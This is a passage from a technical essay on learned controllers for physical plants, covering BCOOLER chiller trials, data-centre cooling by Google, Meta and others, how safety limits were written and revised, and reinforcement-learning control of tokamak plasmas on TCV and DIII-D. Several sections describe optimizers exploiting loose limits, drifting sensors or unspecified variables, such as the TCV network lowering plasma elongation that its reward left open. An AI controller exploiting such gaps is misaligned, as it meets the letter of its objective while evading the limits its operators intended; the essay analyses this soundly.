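C would save the most energy, and its mean prediction is within the limit, but the filter removes it because the networks' predictions for it differ too much. In normal operation the controller picks A. When it explores, it is about 1.3 times as likely to pick B as A. It still can't pick C, because exploratory actions have to pass the same filter. Exploring 5 percent of the time amounts to about 14 exploratory commands in a day of AI control.

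The margin relies on the ten networks disagreeing when their predictions are wrong. But they all have the same structure and learn from the same readings, so a faulty sensor can mislead them all in the same way, and *σ* then stays small despite the error. The short prediction horizon is another weakness, because a problem that takes an hour to build up does not appear in a 15-minute forecast until it is close.

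Luo and colleagues ran into that second problem with the number of chillers. Each chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours, to protect the machines, so before turning one off, a controller had to predict whether the others could carry the load for that long. The engineers wrote rules for this decision instead of leaving it to the networks. They also kept the order in which the chillers took turns out of AI control, because the effects of that choice last for weeks. This left the optimizer with quick adjustments whose mistakes it could correct a few minutes later, and the engineers' choice of tasks accounts for some of its good behaviour.

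If no candidate survived the filter, as happened when limits conflicted, the plant went back to its conventional rules.

### Learning what a command does

Predicting a plant's energy use is easier than predicting how a control action will change it. Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of data recorded under conventional control rules. These rules always respond to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings hardly varied in the data. The first networks predicted energy use well from the weather and the load, but their predictions often didn't depend on the action. Such a model can be accurate on past data and still be useless for choosing between actions.

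To catch this, the engineers wrote tests based on known behaviour of the plant. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. A good model should predict this difference when only the number of chillers changes. The team collected a few dozen such relationships, and a new model's average error on them became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

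To improve the models, the engineers cut the 176 available readings to 50 and chose a separate selection for each group of predictions. The networks still didn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team eventually trained them only on data that BCOOLER had produced while running the plant, and discarded the data from the conventional rules, although there was about ten times more of it. The program retrained the networks every day on everything collected so far, which grew by only about 300 examples a day.

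The networks became accurate because the controller tried different actions on a real plant, and building managers could accept this because the trials had limits and a backup. The envelope blocked bad commands and also allowed the experiments that improved the optimizer, which makes it harder to divide the credit between the two.

### The BCOOLER trials

During the three-month trials, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the conventional rules, so that both ran under similar weather and weekly patterns of use. They discarded the two hours after each handover, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and building load and compared the controllers only within each group.

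BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than conventional rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Engineers had tuned those rules while preparing the buildings for the trial, so an untuned plant might have saved more. The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the equipment ran near full capacity, which left few choices to optimize.

These numbers are smaller than Google's 30 percent but come from a much better comparison. BCOOLER's savings grew during the trial too. Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and the arrival of autumn as possible reasons, but they could not tell which mattered. The same factors could explain Google's rising curve, which is a reason to interpret it cautiously. Luo and colleagues also could not test what each of their design choices contributed, because every variant would have needed weeks on the real plant.

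BCOOLER saved energy partly by changing the balance between chillers and cooling towers. The conventional rules kept the condenser-water setpoint fixed, while BCOOLER usually set it lower. This used more energy in the towers but saved even more in the chillers.

Another came from a disagreement between sensors. Water in the shared supply pipe could be no warmer than 45 °F, and running at that limit sometimes used the least energy. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the pipe sensor showed 43 °F. BCOOLER could set the chiller to 47 °F and bring the pipe reading up to the limit. Luo and colleagues count this as correcting a miscalibrated sensor, which is fair if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the pipe sensor read 2 °F low, BCOOLER would send out water at 47 °F while the pipe sensor showed 45 °F. Like the MPC controller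 with a biased analyser, BCOOLER can only keep the measured value within a limit.

### Experiments, old records and simulators

BCOOLER experimented for as long as it ran. Other teams have tried to limit experiments on the real plant to a few hours, or to avoid them entirely.

Another Google team took the first route on the floor of a large data centre, where dozens of air-handling units blow cooled air towards the servers. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, reported in 2018 how their software learned to set each unit's fan speed and water valve. For three hours it changed the controls at random:

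$$u_{t+1}=\max\left(u_{\min},\ \min\left(u_{\max},\ u_t+v_t\right)\right),\qquad v_t\sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta)$$

Here *u* is a fan speed or valve opening. The rule keeps it within a range that past operation had shown to be safe and limits each step to at most Δ, since abrupt changes may wear out the hardware. Both limits are action constraints, so they held even while the software had no useful model of the room.

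From these data the program fitted a linear model:

$$x_t=\sum_{k=1}^{5}A_k\,x_{t-k}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}B_k\,u_{t-k}+C\,d_{t-1}$$

The vector *x* holds the temperatures and air pressures, and *d* holds conditions the controller cannot change, such as the heat from the servers. The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* are mostly zeros, because a sensor responds only to nearby units. The system then worked as ordinary model-predictive control (MPC), replanning at each 30-second step within the same clamped range. Its objective included a temperature target, with no hard limit on temperature.

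The team also trained a model on a week of ordinary operation, which provided 56 times as much data as the three hours of random changes. When both controllers held conditions close to target, the one based on the random changes did so at about 7 percent lower cost. This agrees with experience with BCOOLER that a small amount of varied data can be more useful than a long record of routine operation.

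The comparison with the existing local controllers was less well matched, because it compared one day of MPC with a week of theirs. MPC cost less overall, but the local controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, and they kept closer to the temperature target. With the same targets as the local controllers, MPC cut the cost by 6 percent. The potential saving of about 9 percent came from a version that directly regulated the air reaching the servers and could hold it at slightly higher temperatures, so part of the gain came from a smaller margin, as it does in refineries.

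In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a method that learns from a fixed record of past operation instead of from experiments. Their data covered 15 to 20 months of operation in two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. A well-known hazard of this method is that when an action is missing from the record, no data can correct an overly optimistic prediction about it. A search for the best-looking action will tend to select actions whose predictions are too optimistic in this way.

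Zhan and colleagues countered this with a training objective that penalized actions for differing from the recorded ones. The objective also required the change the model predicted going forward in time to match, with opposite sign, the change it predicted going backward. On a small test rig with 22 servers, a version without this requirement saved less energy.

The temperature limits were part of the reward:

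$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^{3}-\beta_2\sum_n \ln\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m \ln\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

For each cooling unit *m*, *f* is the fan speed, *o* the valve opening and *L* the temperature of the air leaving it. Fan speed is cubed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. *T<sub>n</sub>* is the temperature at sensor *n* in the cold aisle, where the servers draw in air, and the two *ρ* are thresholds. Before weighting, a sensor's penalty is 0.05 at 3 °C below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at 3 °C above it. An overheated cold aisle therefore lowers the score, but the formula does not rule it out. Luo and colleagues had rejected this approach because they found it very hard to choose penalty values. Zhan and colleagues report that multiplying the cold-aisle weight by 5 or 10 made little difference on their rig.

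The controller ran in the data centre for 2,000 hours during 2024, about 83 days, with no reported violation of a safety or operating limit. How much those hours prove is a statistical question, but tests on the rig give more direct evidence about the optimizer. The team ran several algorithms there for six hours each at three levels of load, with a stricter limit of 22 °C instead of the usual 25 °C. Two of the other learning algorithms used less energy than the team's own method but repeatedly broke the limit, which the team's method never did. Zhan and colleagues mention no filter that would have stopped the bad commands, so in these tests the choice of optimizer determined whether the limit held.

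The reported energy savings of 14 to 21 percent cover the cooling units in the server rooms but not the chillers that supply the cold water. In one room, the cooling units used about 25 kilowatts and the servers 550, so the controller saved at most about 5 kilowatts there. The highest percentages also come from comparing runs in October and November with conventional control on two days in May. Separate before-and-after tests in the autumn did show a clear drop in energy use, with no visible extra burden on the cold water supply.

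A gradual rollout was one safeguard outside the optimizer. The data centre's operator let the AI control only 4 units in a room at first, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. In the early stages, the conventionally controlled units could have made up for a mistake. The team also tested candidate models on past data and inspected their proposed actions before connecting them.

The software sent its commands straight to the cooling units. It discarded faulty sensor data and averaged each new command with the previous four. This prevents abrupt changes, but part of every command is based on readings up to 20 minutes old. Rooms returned to conventional control between experiments, so switching back was possible. But Zhan and colleagues describe no automatic failover, no independent check on commands and no procedure for an operator to take over, all of which Google's list includes. They acknowledge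 that penalties in the reward may not ensure safety under some special conditions. It is therefore harder to credit the clean record to a safety envelope than in Google's case, though the data centre may have had protections that the paper does not mention.

In 2024 Meta reported that it had trained an RL controller in a physics-based simulation of a data centre, starting from real past conditions and adding situations that had not yet occurred. From 2021 the controller directly set the supply airflow in one data-centre region. Fan energy fell by 20 percent on average and water use by 4 percent, and temperatures never left their specified range. The result is a counterexample to the later claim by Zhan and colleagues that simulators are too inaccurate to produce controllers that work in real data centres. However, Meta's controller chose only one setpoint, and engineers kept the permitted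 temperature and humidity ranges fixed.

| System | What it commands | Main source of training data | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Recommendations to operators | Past records | Same site, recommendations off | Up to 40% of cooling energy |
| Gamble and Gao | Data-centre cooling plant | Plant data, growing during use | Performance before AI control | 12%, rising to about 30%, per ton of cooling |
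| Luo and colleagues | Chiller plants of buildings | Its own operation | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% of plant energy |
| Lazic and colleagues | Fans and valves on a server floor | Three hours of random changes | A week of local control | About 9% of floor cooling cost (potential) |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves in server rooms | Past records | Conventional control on other days | 14–21% of the cooling units' energy |
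| Meta | Supply airflow | Simulation | Original airflow control | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water |

The last column does not give a fair ranking of the methods, because the baselines and equipment differ in every row. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the wider field, where the savings reported for different families of methods overlap almost completely. It also finds that real trials are rare. Judging from abstracts, 18 of 28 control studies tested their method only in simulation, and 5 tested it on physical hardware or in a working facility. The successes in the table come from the small group of controllers that someone trusted enough to connect to real equipment.

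### Is Google's system reinforcement learning?

Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER an RL algorithm and describe its core as similar to the one that cools Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts BCOOLER as RL, but would count Google's system only if a public primary source established that it uses RL and not predictive control. Most of Luo's co-authors worked at DeepMind or Google, so their remark comes close to being such a source, but they claim only that the two are similar. The five-minute cycle that Gamble and Gao describe would fit either RL or predictive control.

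The distinction between reinforcement learning (RL) and model predictive control (MPC) is small. BCOOLER and MPC both make predictions and use them to search for actions, although MPC plans a sequence of actions. Lazic and colleagues use MPC in their paper's title and also call the work model-based RL.

For safety, it matters more whether a controller experiments on live equipment and whether it keeps changing after people have approved it. BCOOLER did both. It was retrained daily, so its three-month record covers a series of slightly different controllers. Gamble and Gao say that Google's system also improved with new data, but they do not say whether it deliberately tried uncertain actions. The eight mechanisms and the 30 percent figure they report describe the system as of August 2018, when direct control had been running for less than a year and there were plans to widen its operating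 range.

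## Writing limits that a controller can read

BCOOLER's goal was simple, to use as little energy as possible, but its limits took far more work to specify. Luo and colleagues specified 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Of the 25 quantities that each of the controller's networks predicted, 24 were used only to check limits. Research on learning systems, by contrast, often treats the goal as the hard part. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, treats the reward as uncertain and assumes that any safety constraints are already well specified.

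Luo and colleagues drew up the list of limits with the facility managers and with Trane, which provided the building management systems. The managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a limit, but they had never had to list all the limits in advance or write them as inequalities that a program could evaluate.

Conventional control did not need such a list. Fixed rules keep a plant within a small part of the states it could reach, so nobody needs to set limits for the rest. Even ten pumps with ten speeds each allow 10 billion combinations, according to Jim Gao, who led DeepMind's energy work and later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control of industrial plants, in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. An optimizer may choose any combination that the list permits, including ones no operator has seen.

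Jim Gao says that Google's first system kept to the operators' existing limits on how quickly a chiller could turn on and off and how slowly a pump could run. Other limits depend on the building, so engineers can't simply copy a list from one to the next. ASHRAE (2021), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives 60 °F as a typical maximum setpoint for chilled water, but advises a lower one if the chillers can't accept that setting or if water that warm could never meet the needs of some of the building's cooling coils. Some plants also need different limits in cold weather, when they can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors.

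### One temperature limit in full

Luo and colleagues print one of the more complicated limits as a single formula. It amounts to three steps:

$$r=l_1+\frac{(o_1-l_2)(h_1-l_1)}{h_2-l_2}$$

$$m=\max\left(\min(r,\ l_1),\ h_1\right)$$

$$t_1\le\min\left(m+3,\ h_3\right)$$

Here *t*<sub>1</sub> is a measured temperature, *r* and *m* are intermediate results, and the other symbols are sensor readings and values that the facility manager chose, some of which change over time. Luo and colleagues don't explain the formula further, but it resembles a common rule that lets the chilled water run warmer when the weather is cool. IES's *Chilled water supply temperature reset*, a help page for building-simulation software, describes a standard version. The water is at 44 °F when the outdoor temperature is 80 °F or higher and at 56 °F when it is 60 °F or lower, and changes linearly in between.

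If *o*<sub>1</sub> is the outdoor temperature, those numbers fit the formula with *l*<sub>1</sub> = 56, *l*<sub>2</sub> = 60, *h*<sub>1</sub> = 44 and *h*<sub>2</sub> = 80. The first step draws a straight line between the two points, and the "min" and "max" in the second step stop the line from extending past those points. The last step adds a tolerance of 3 degrees and caps the result at *h*<sub>3</sub>. If *h*<sub>3</sub> is set to 57 °F for illustration, the water may reach 47 °F on an 80-degree day, 53 °F on a 70-degree day and 57 °F on a 60-degree day.

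Swapping 44 and 56 by mistake would disable most of this. The "max" would always return 56, so the limit would be 57 °F in any weather, which is 10 degrees too loose on the hottest days. The formula would still be valid, so the software would not reject it.

### Limits that were too strict

The list needed many revisions once BCOOLER started using it. Some limits contradicted each other, which the team discovered when the controller discarded every candidate action in some steps and so produced none. In an invented example, one limit requires 1,600 gallons of condenser water a minute for each running chiller, while another allows only one pump at low load. Each limit is sensible alone, but if a pump delivers at most 3,000 gallons a minute, no command satisfies both at low load with two chillers running. The engineers narrowed down which limits conflicted and worked out with Trane and the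 facility managers which ones the plant needed.

Good limits can also rule out every action if the networks disagree too much, because BCOOLER's safety margin grows with their disagreement. If a temperature has to stay between 41 and 45 °F, no action can pass once that disagreement exceeds 2 °F in both predictions.

Some observation constraints were so tight that the conventional rules also broke them. Luo and colleagues noticed this by comparing how often each controller satisfied each constraint, and worked with Trane to correct them. Deciding that a constraint was wrong took some judgement, because the comparison would have looked the same if the constraint had been right and the plant had always run badly.

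The list also ruled out actions that the plant could evidently tolerate. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those made under the conventional rules, and several times found that the rules had led to an action BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed those constraints.

In every example Luo and colleagues give of revising the list, the original limit was too strict. Comparison with the old rules works well for finding such limits, because the plant's history shows that the forbidden action did no obvious harm. But it can't reveal a missing limit on an action that was never taken under the old rules, and an optimizer finds much of its savings through such actions.

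A person watching the plant might still recognise a dangerous action, but experts can misjudge unfamiliar ones. Jim Gao recalls reviewing the AI's recommendations with plant operators at a Google data centre in Iowa. They thought it had learned the wrong thing, but they tried the recommendations anyway and energy use fell sharply. Gao sells such systems, and his anecdote is about failing to recognise a saving, so it doesn't show how well they would have spotted a danger.

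### What BCOOLER could guarantee

The facility managers required that BCOOLER never break an action constraint, which it could promise because it checked each command before sending it.

An observation constraint also depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the state of the equipment. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt build up, and become more efficient as soon as someone cleans them. A network that learned from the dirty chiller will make wrong predictions until it has enough new data. Some constraints also required the controller to look several steps ahead. The managers therefore accepted small violations of observation constraints, and the plant automatically returned to the conventional rules if a violation exceeded a set tolerance.

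The guarantee on commands covers only the numbers that BCOOLER sent. The building management system could modify those numbers, and during the trial engineers made several changes to the software that translated them into equipment commands. The guarantee also applies only to the limits as written, so obeying an action constraint perfectly gives no protection if the number in it is wrong.

### The case of the two thermometers

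BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the reading in the shared supply pipe up to its 45 °F limit. This was safe only if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one.

Let *T* be the true temperature of the water, *b<sub>c</sub>* the error of the chiller's sensor and *b<sub>p</sub>* the error of the pipe's sensor. For simplicity, suppose that one chiller is running, the water does not warm up between the two sensors and the controller keeps no safety margin. The chiller adjusts itself until its own sensor matches the setpoint *s*, so *T* = *s* − *b<sub>c</sub>*. The pipe sensor then shows *s* − *b<sub>c</sub>* + *b<sub>p</sub>*. To bring that reading up to 45, the controller sets *s* = 45 + *b<sub>c</sub>* − *b<sub>p</sub>*, and the true temperature becomes

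$$T=45-b_p$$

The learned correction removes the chiller sensor's error completely and passes on the whole of the pipe sensor's error.

| Fault | Chiller fixed at 45 °F: true temperature | Pipe reading | Learned setpoint | True temperature | Pipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2 °F high | 43 | 43 | 47 | 45 | 45 |
| Pipe sensor reads 2 °F low | 45 | 43 | 47 | **47** | 45 |
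| Pipe sensor reads 2 °F high | 45 | 47 | 43 | 43 | 45 |

Luo and colleagues describe only the case in the first row. The second row is an inference from the arithmetic. The two sensors give exactly the same readings in both rows, so the controller could not distinguish the two cases however much data it collected from them. With the chiller fixed at 45 °F, the faulty pipe sensor would have had no effect on the water. The controller made the true temperature depend on that sensor when it learned to correct for the difference.

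Sensors drift like this often enough to matter. Luo and colleagues show a chiller sensor whose readings drifted from the pipe sensor's, then jumped when someone recalibrated it. They add that even well-calibrated sensors can differ slightly because they sit at different points in the plant.

A sensor that reads low can also make the plant look better. In *Performance of Energy Consumption and Indoor Air Quality*, Jiao, He and colleagues simulated a four-storey building in Wuhan over one summer with a chilled-water setpoint of 7 °C. They added errors from +2 to −4 °C to the sensor that measures the temperature of the water leaving the chiller. When the sensor read high, the chiller overcooled the water and energy use rose. When it read low, the water was warmer than intended and energy use fell, and was lowest at an error of −3 °C. Comfort suffered less than when the sensor read high, so a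 fault like this may do little harm in an ordinary building, though the lower energy bill would make it look like an improvement.

In *Performance of Fully Fault Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Chilled Water Plants*, Yang, Lin and Zhang tested a controller that adapts its model to faults. It coped with several errors in the chilled-water sensor, but not with errors in the sensor for the air supplied to the building. When that sensor read 2 or 4 °C high, energy use rose by 39 or 74 percent respectively, but operation stayed safe. When it read low, the controller failed to identify the fault, and they classed all 168 hours of operation as unsafe. Somebody would probably investigate a 74 percent rise in energy use, but they would not have that warning when the sensor reads low.

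CopperTree Analytics' *Chilled Water System* describes a fault-detection rule that compares the chiller's water sensor with the shared one and raises a flag if they differ by too much for too long. The rule could catch the 2 °F disagreement, but someone would still have to measure the water with a third thermometer to find out which sensor was wrong.

Engineers could also have capped the chiller setpoint at 45 °F, an action constraint that BCOOLER could guarantee. With both limits in place, the two sensors would have to read low at the same time before the true temperature could settle above 45 °F. But whenever the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, the cap would cause 2 °F of unnecessary cooling, wasting some of the energy that BCOOLER was meant to save.

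### Visible errors, hidden errors and the optimizer

Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the limits. This mistake can be obvious or invisible, depending on its direction. Suppose a sensor reports in Fahrenheit and someone enters the 45 °F limit in Celsius, as 7.2. Every normal reading is then far above the limit, so no candidate passes and the plant goes back to its old rules. If the sensor instead reports in Celsius and the limit stays at 45, the water would have to reach 45 °C (113 °F) to break it. The controller then keeps running normally with effectively no limit.

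People usually notice when a limit is too strict, because they look for the cause of missing actions or lost savings. When a limit is missing or too loose, or a sensor drifts, the only symptom may be a lower energy bill. An optimizer tends to exploit these hidden errors, even without detecting them, because it picks whichever permitted action has the best predicted score. The errors matter more when a plant runs close to its limits, as refineries do.

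Selection has a similar effect on random prediction errors. Suppose 100 candidate actions would each bring the water to 45.5 °F, half a degree over the limit, and save more energy than any permitted action. Suppose also that the prediction errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °F. The filter wrongly passes each of these actions with a probability of just under 5 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is over 99 percent. The optimizer then picks one that got through. Requiring a margin of one standard deviation, as BCOOLER does, cuts that chance to about 32 percent. The effect would be weaker in practice because similar actions tend to have similar errors, which makes real errors less independent.

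Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured a related bias during training. They took two existing algorithms' estimates of how badly a policy would violate its constraints and compared them with the true average over 1,000 simulated runs. Both algorithms consistently underestimated the violations, so they selected high-reward actions that looked safe but were not. Their remedy stores unsafe states that the controller has visited and raises the violation estimates for similar states. It reduced violations in simulation, but it works only if the program can identify a state as unsafe, so it does not help with limits that nobody wrote down.

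Software might be able to infer some of the unwritten limits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that trains a policy to earn as much of a known reward as possible, compares the states it visits with a record of what an expert did, and forbids those the expert avoided. Old cooling records would be a poor source for this, because conventional rules are not designed to save as much energy as possible. The rules at BCOOLER's sites kept the condenser-water setpoint fixed, so the method might wrongly forbid the colder water that saved energy.

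*TraCeS* (2025) uses labels on whole runs to learn which moments broke an unstated limit. This suits facility managers, who can recognise a violation more easily than define one, but the data must include some violations.

A second list of limits, like the one in Google's local control system, catches a hidden error in the first only if it doesn't contain the same error. If the same operators wrote both lists, they may have left the same limit out of both, and if both checks use the same drifting sensor, both will let the same bad command through. Time in service gives some further protection, but as Rawat notes, BCOOLER has been tested in only two field experiments, with no lasting rollout. Three months at each site was long enough to find limits that stopped the controller from working, but a missing limit that matters only in a rare heatwave, or a sensor that drifts by a degree a year,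 could easily have gone unnoticed.

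## Reinforcement learning control of tokamak plasma

BCOOLER's trials each lasted three months, while learned controllers on tokamaks run for a few seconds before the plasma ends. Plasma control also leaves less room for error than cooling a building, because a plasma can hit the wall within milliseconds of going wrong.

### Why the plasma needs fast control

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine plasma in a doughnut-shaped ring. One set of coils produces a field that runs the long way around the ring, and a current through the plasma adds a twist, so the field lines spiral. Another set, the poloidal field coils, pushes and pulls on the plasma to set its position and cross-sectional shape. Magnetic controllers command this second set.

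Physicists like to stretch the cross-section vertically, because a taller plasma holds its heat better. Stretching also makes the plasma unstable. Currents that flow in the same direction attract each other, so coils above and below the plasma can stretch it by pulling from both sides. If the plasma drifts up a little, the upper coil pulls harder and the lower one pulls less, which moves it further up. A small displacement *z*<sub>0</sub> grows exponentially:

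$$z(t)=z_0\,e^{\gamma t}$$

The metal vessel slows this growth because the moving plasma induces currents in the walls that push it back, but those currents decay. In one experiment by Degrave and colleagues, the plasma was 1.9 times as tall as it was wide and the growth rate *γ* exceeded 1,400 per second. At that rate, a displacement of 1 millimetre grows to 10 centimetres in about 3.3 milliseconds, far too fast for a person to react. Even with a controller that acts every 0.1 milliseconds, the displacement grows by 15 percent between commands.

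Most tokamaks use PID control, a feedback rule that responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Engineers tune separate loops for the vertical position, the radial position and the plasma current. They often add an outer loop for the shape, which needs software to infer the plasma's edge from magnetic measurements. A new shape can require a lot of retuning. Degrave and colleagues wanted to replace that work with a description of the desired plasma and a few days of training.

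### What a disruption does to the machine

Disruptions tend to happen when a plasma is running close to its operating limits and an instability or control fault occurs, according to lecture slides by Rea (2026). In a disruption, the plasma loses its heat to the wall and its current collapses, which puts large magnetic forces on the vessel.

This is much worse in larger machines. At a given pressure, the heat in a plasma grows with its volume, while the wall area that absorbs it grows more slowly. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, will have a plasma ring with a radius of 6.2 metres, about seven times TCV's 0.88 metres. At the same pressure, its wall would therefore have to absorb about seven times as much heat per square metre. ITER's plasma will also have a much higher pressure, and its planned current of 15 million amperes is 100 times the current in the TCV experiments.

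In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma. In a power plant, one unmitigated disruption might stop operation for months.

Research machines, by contrast, disrupt often. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 disruptions in 251 shots on EXL-50U, which the Chinese company ENN operates. Loss of vertical control accounted for 77 percent of them. On JET, a much larger European tokamak, better operating scenarios cut the disruption rate from about 15 percent to below 4 percent over a decade. A research tokamak would therefore probably survive a bad controller, so the absence of damage is weak evidence that its controller is good.

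### Training the TCV controller

Degrave and colleagues began by turning the experimenters' wishes into a score. For each objective, such as the plasma current or the distance from the boundary to a set of target points, the program measured the error and converted it to a quality *q* between 0 and 1. It then combined the qualities with a rule that favours improving the worst one. One such rule is the weighted geometric mean:

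$$r=\prod_i q_i^{\,w_i},\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

If three equally weighted objectives score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.63 and their geometric mean is 0.43. With the geometric mean, excellent control of the plasma current compensates less for a badly wrong plasma shape. One second of perfect control earned 100 points, while crossing an operational limit incurred a large penalty.

Each training episode simulated up to one second, starting from a plasma state reconstructed from an earlier TCV shot. The program drew the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile at random from ranges based on experiments, and did not give the network these values. It also added sensor noise, delays and voltage offsets like those of the real hardware. The network therefore had to learn a policy that worked across many slightly different plasmas.

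This variation helps only where the simulator is roughly right. The team knew of regions where the simulator was inaccurate, and a policy that visited them in training could come to depend on effects that do not exist. They therefore reduced the reward or ended the episode when the simulated plasma entered such a region, a technique they call learned-region avoidance. The technique also helped with a fault in TCV's power supplies. When a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, the supply can get stuck at zero current. The team marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the network learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current.

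Training used two networks, a critic and a policy. The critic, with 718,337 parameters and a memory of earlier readings, estimated how much reward would follow from an action. The policy, with 266,280 parameters, chose the action, and only the policy ran on the tokamak. It had to be small because TCV's control system leaves 50 microseconds for the calculation in each 100-microsecond cycle. During training, the policy varied its voltages at random to explore. For the experiments, the team removed the randomness and froze the weights, so the same readings always produced the same voltages. An automated benchmark checked that the compiled program finished within the time limit.

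The frozen policy turns 92 magnetic and current readings directly into 19 voltages. It no longer searches for commands, so unlike BCOOLER it has no list of candidates to filter.

Every shot began under a conventional controller, which controlled the plasma's position and current while it formed. At a preset time, 87 milliseconds into the first test, the control system switched to the network.

### What the network did on TCV

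The first test covered basic manoeuvres. The network raised the current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma and moved it 10 centimetres vertically. It then formed an X-point, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself and the plasma's exhaust can leave in a controlled way. It ended by returning the plasma to its starting condition and lowering the current to 70 kiloamperes for a safe shutdown. The team considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable.

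| Experiment | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manoeuvres | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 | 0.65 |

These are root-mean-square errors. A tokamak plasma usually has a D-shaped cross-section, and negative triangularity reverses the D. A snowflake has two X-points close together, which spreads the exhaust over more of the wall. The network reduced the distance between these points from 34 centimetres to 6.6, although their positions were off by 3.7 centimetres on average. In another experiment, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel throughout the 200-millisecond test.

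The table shows accuracy only for successful shots, because Degrave and colleagues do not report how many failed. They state that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

When the team rewarded only the plasma's position and current, the network produced a plasma with low elongation, which removed the vertical instability. This result bears on Russell's argument about neglected variables, because the reward left elongation unspecified and the network moved it to a value that made control easier. The low elongation happened to be safer, but it would have spoiled an experiment that needed an elongated plasma.

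Some quantities also stayed slightly off target for the whole shot. Tracey and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up whose authors include Paduraru and Lazic from the cooling work. In simulation, their changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65 percent and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. New experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

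### Trading pressure against the risk of tearing

A plasma held in the right place can still disrupt because of instabilities inside it. Its magnetic field lines lie on nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion. In a tearing instability, some lines break and reconnect to form islands, and the plasma loses energy. According to Seo and colleagues, this is the leading cause of disruptions, especially under the conditions planned for ITER. Raising the pressure improves fusion output but tends to bring the instability closer, so running a tokamak, like running a refinery, involves getting the most from a process near a limit.

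Seo and colleagues worked on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States. They first trained a neural network on past shots to predict the plasma's pressure and its "tearability" 25 milliseconds ahead. Tearability runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that tearing is more likely. This network then served as the simulator in which a second network, the controller, learned by reinforcement learning. The controller's reward was:

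$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k\\ k-T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *β<sub>N</sub>* is the normalized plasma pressure, *T* is the predicted tearability and *k* is a threshold the team chose. With *k* = 0.5 and *β<sub>N</sub>* = 2.3, the reward is 2.3 at a tearability of 0.49 and −0.01 at 0.51. This penalizes even a small excess heavily, unlike a soft limit in MPC. The threshold is still an observation constraint, and it is only as reliable as the prediction of *T*.

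The controller set the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the upper part of the plasma. DIII-D's existing control system calculated the coil currents and individual beam powers needed to achieve them.

Under conventional control at a pressure of 2.3, a large tearing instability appeared after 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds. A conventional shot at a pressure of 1.7 stayed stable. The learned controller with *k* = 0.5 kept the plasma stable until the planned end of the high-current phase and achieved a higher total pressure over time than the stable conventional shot. With *k* = 0.7 the plasma also did not disrupt, but its estimated tearability stayed near 0.7 later in the shot.

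The most cautious controller, with *k* = 0.2, failed. It kept tearability below 0.2 for five seconds, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The predictor could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to cut the beam power further, but the power was already at a preset lower bound. The team had set that bound to keep the plasma out of a state with poorer confinement, but had not included it in training.

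So a limit outside the optimizer contributed to the disruption. The limit was there to protect performance, but it blocked an action the controller had learned to rely on. Seo and colleagues blame this for the failure, although nobody knows whether less beam power would have prevented the disruption. Training with the machine's actual limits would at least have let the controller learn other responses, such as acting earlier or changing the plasma's shape.

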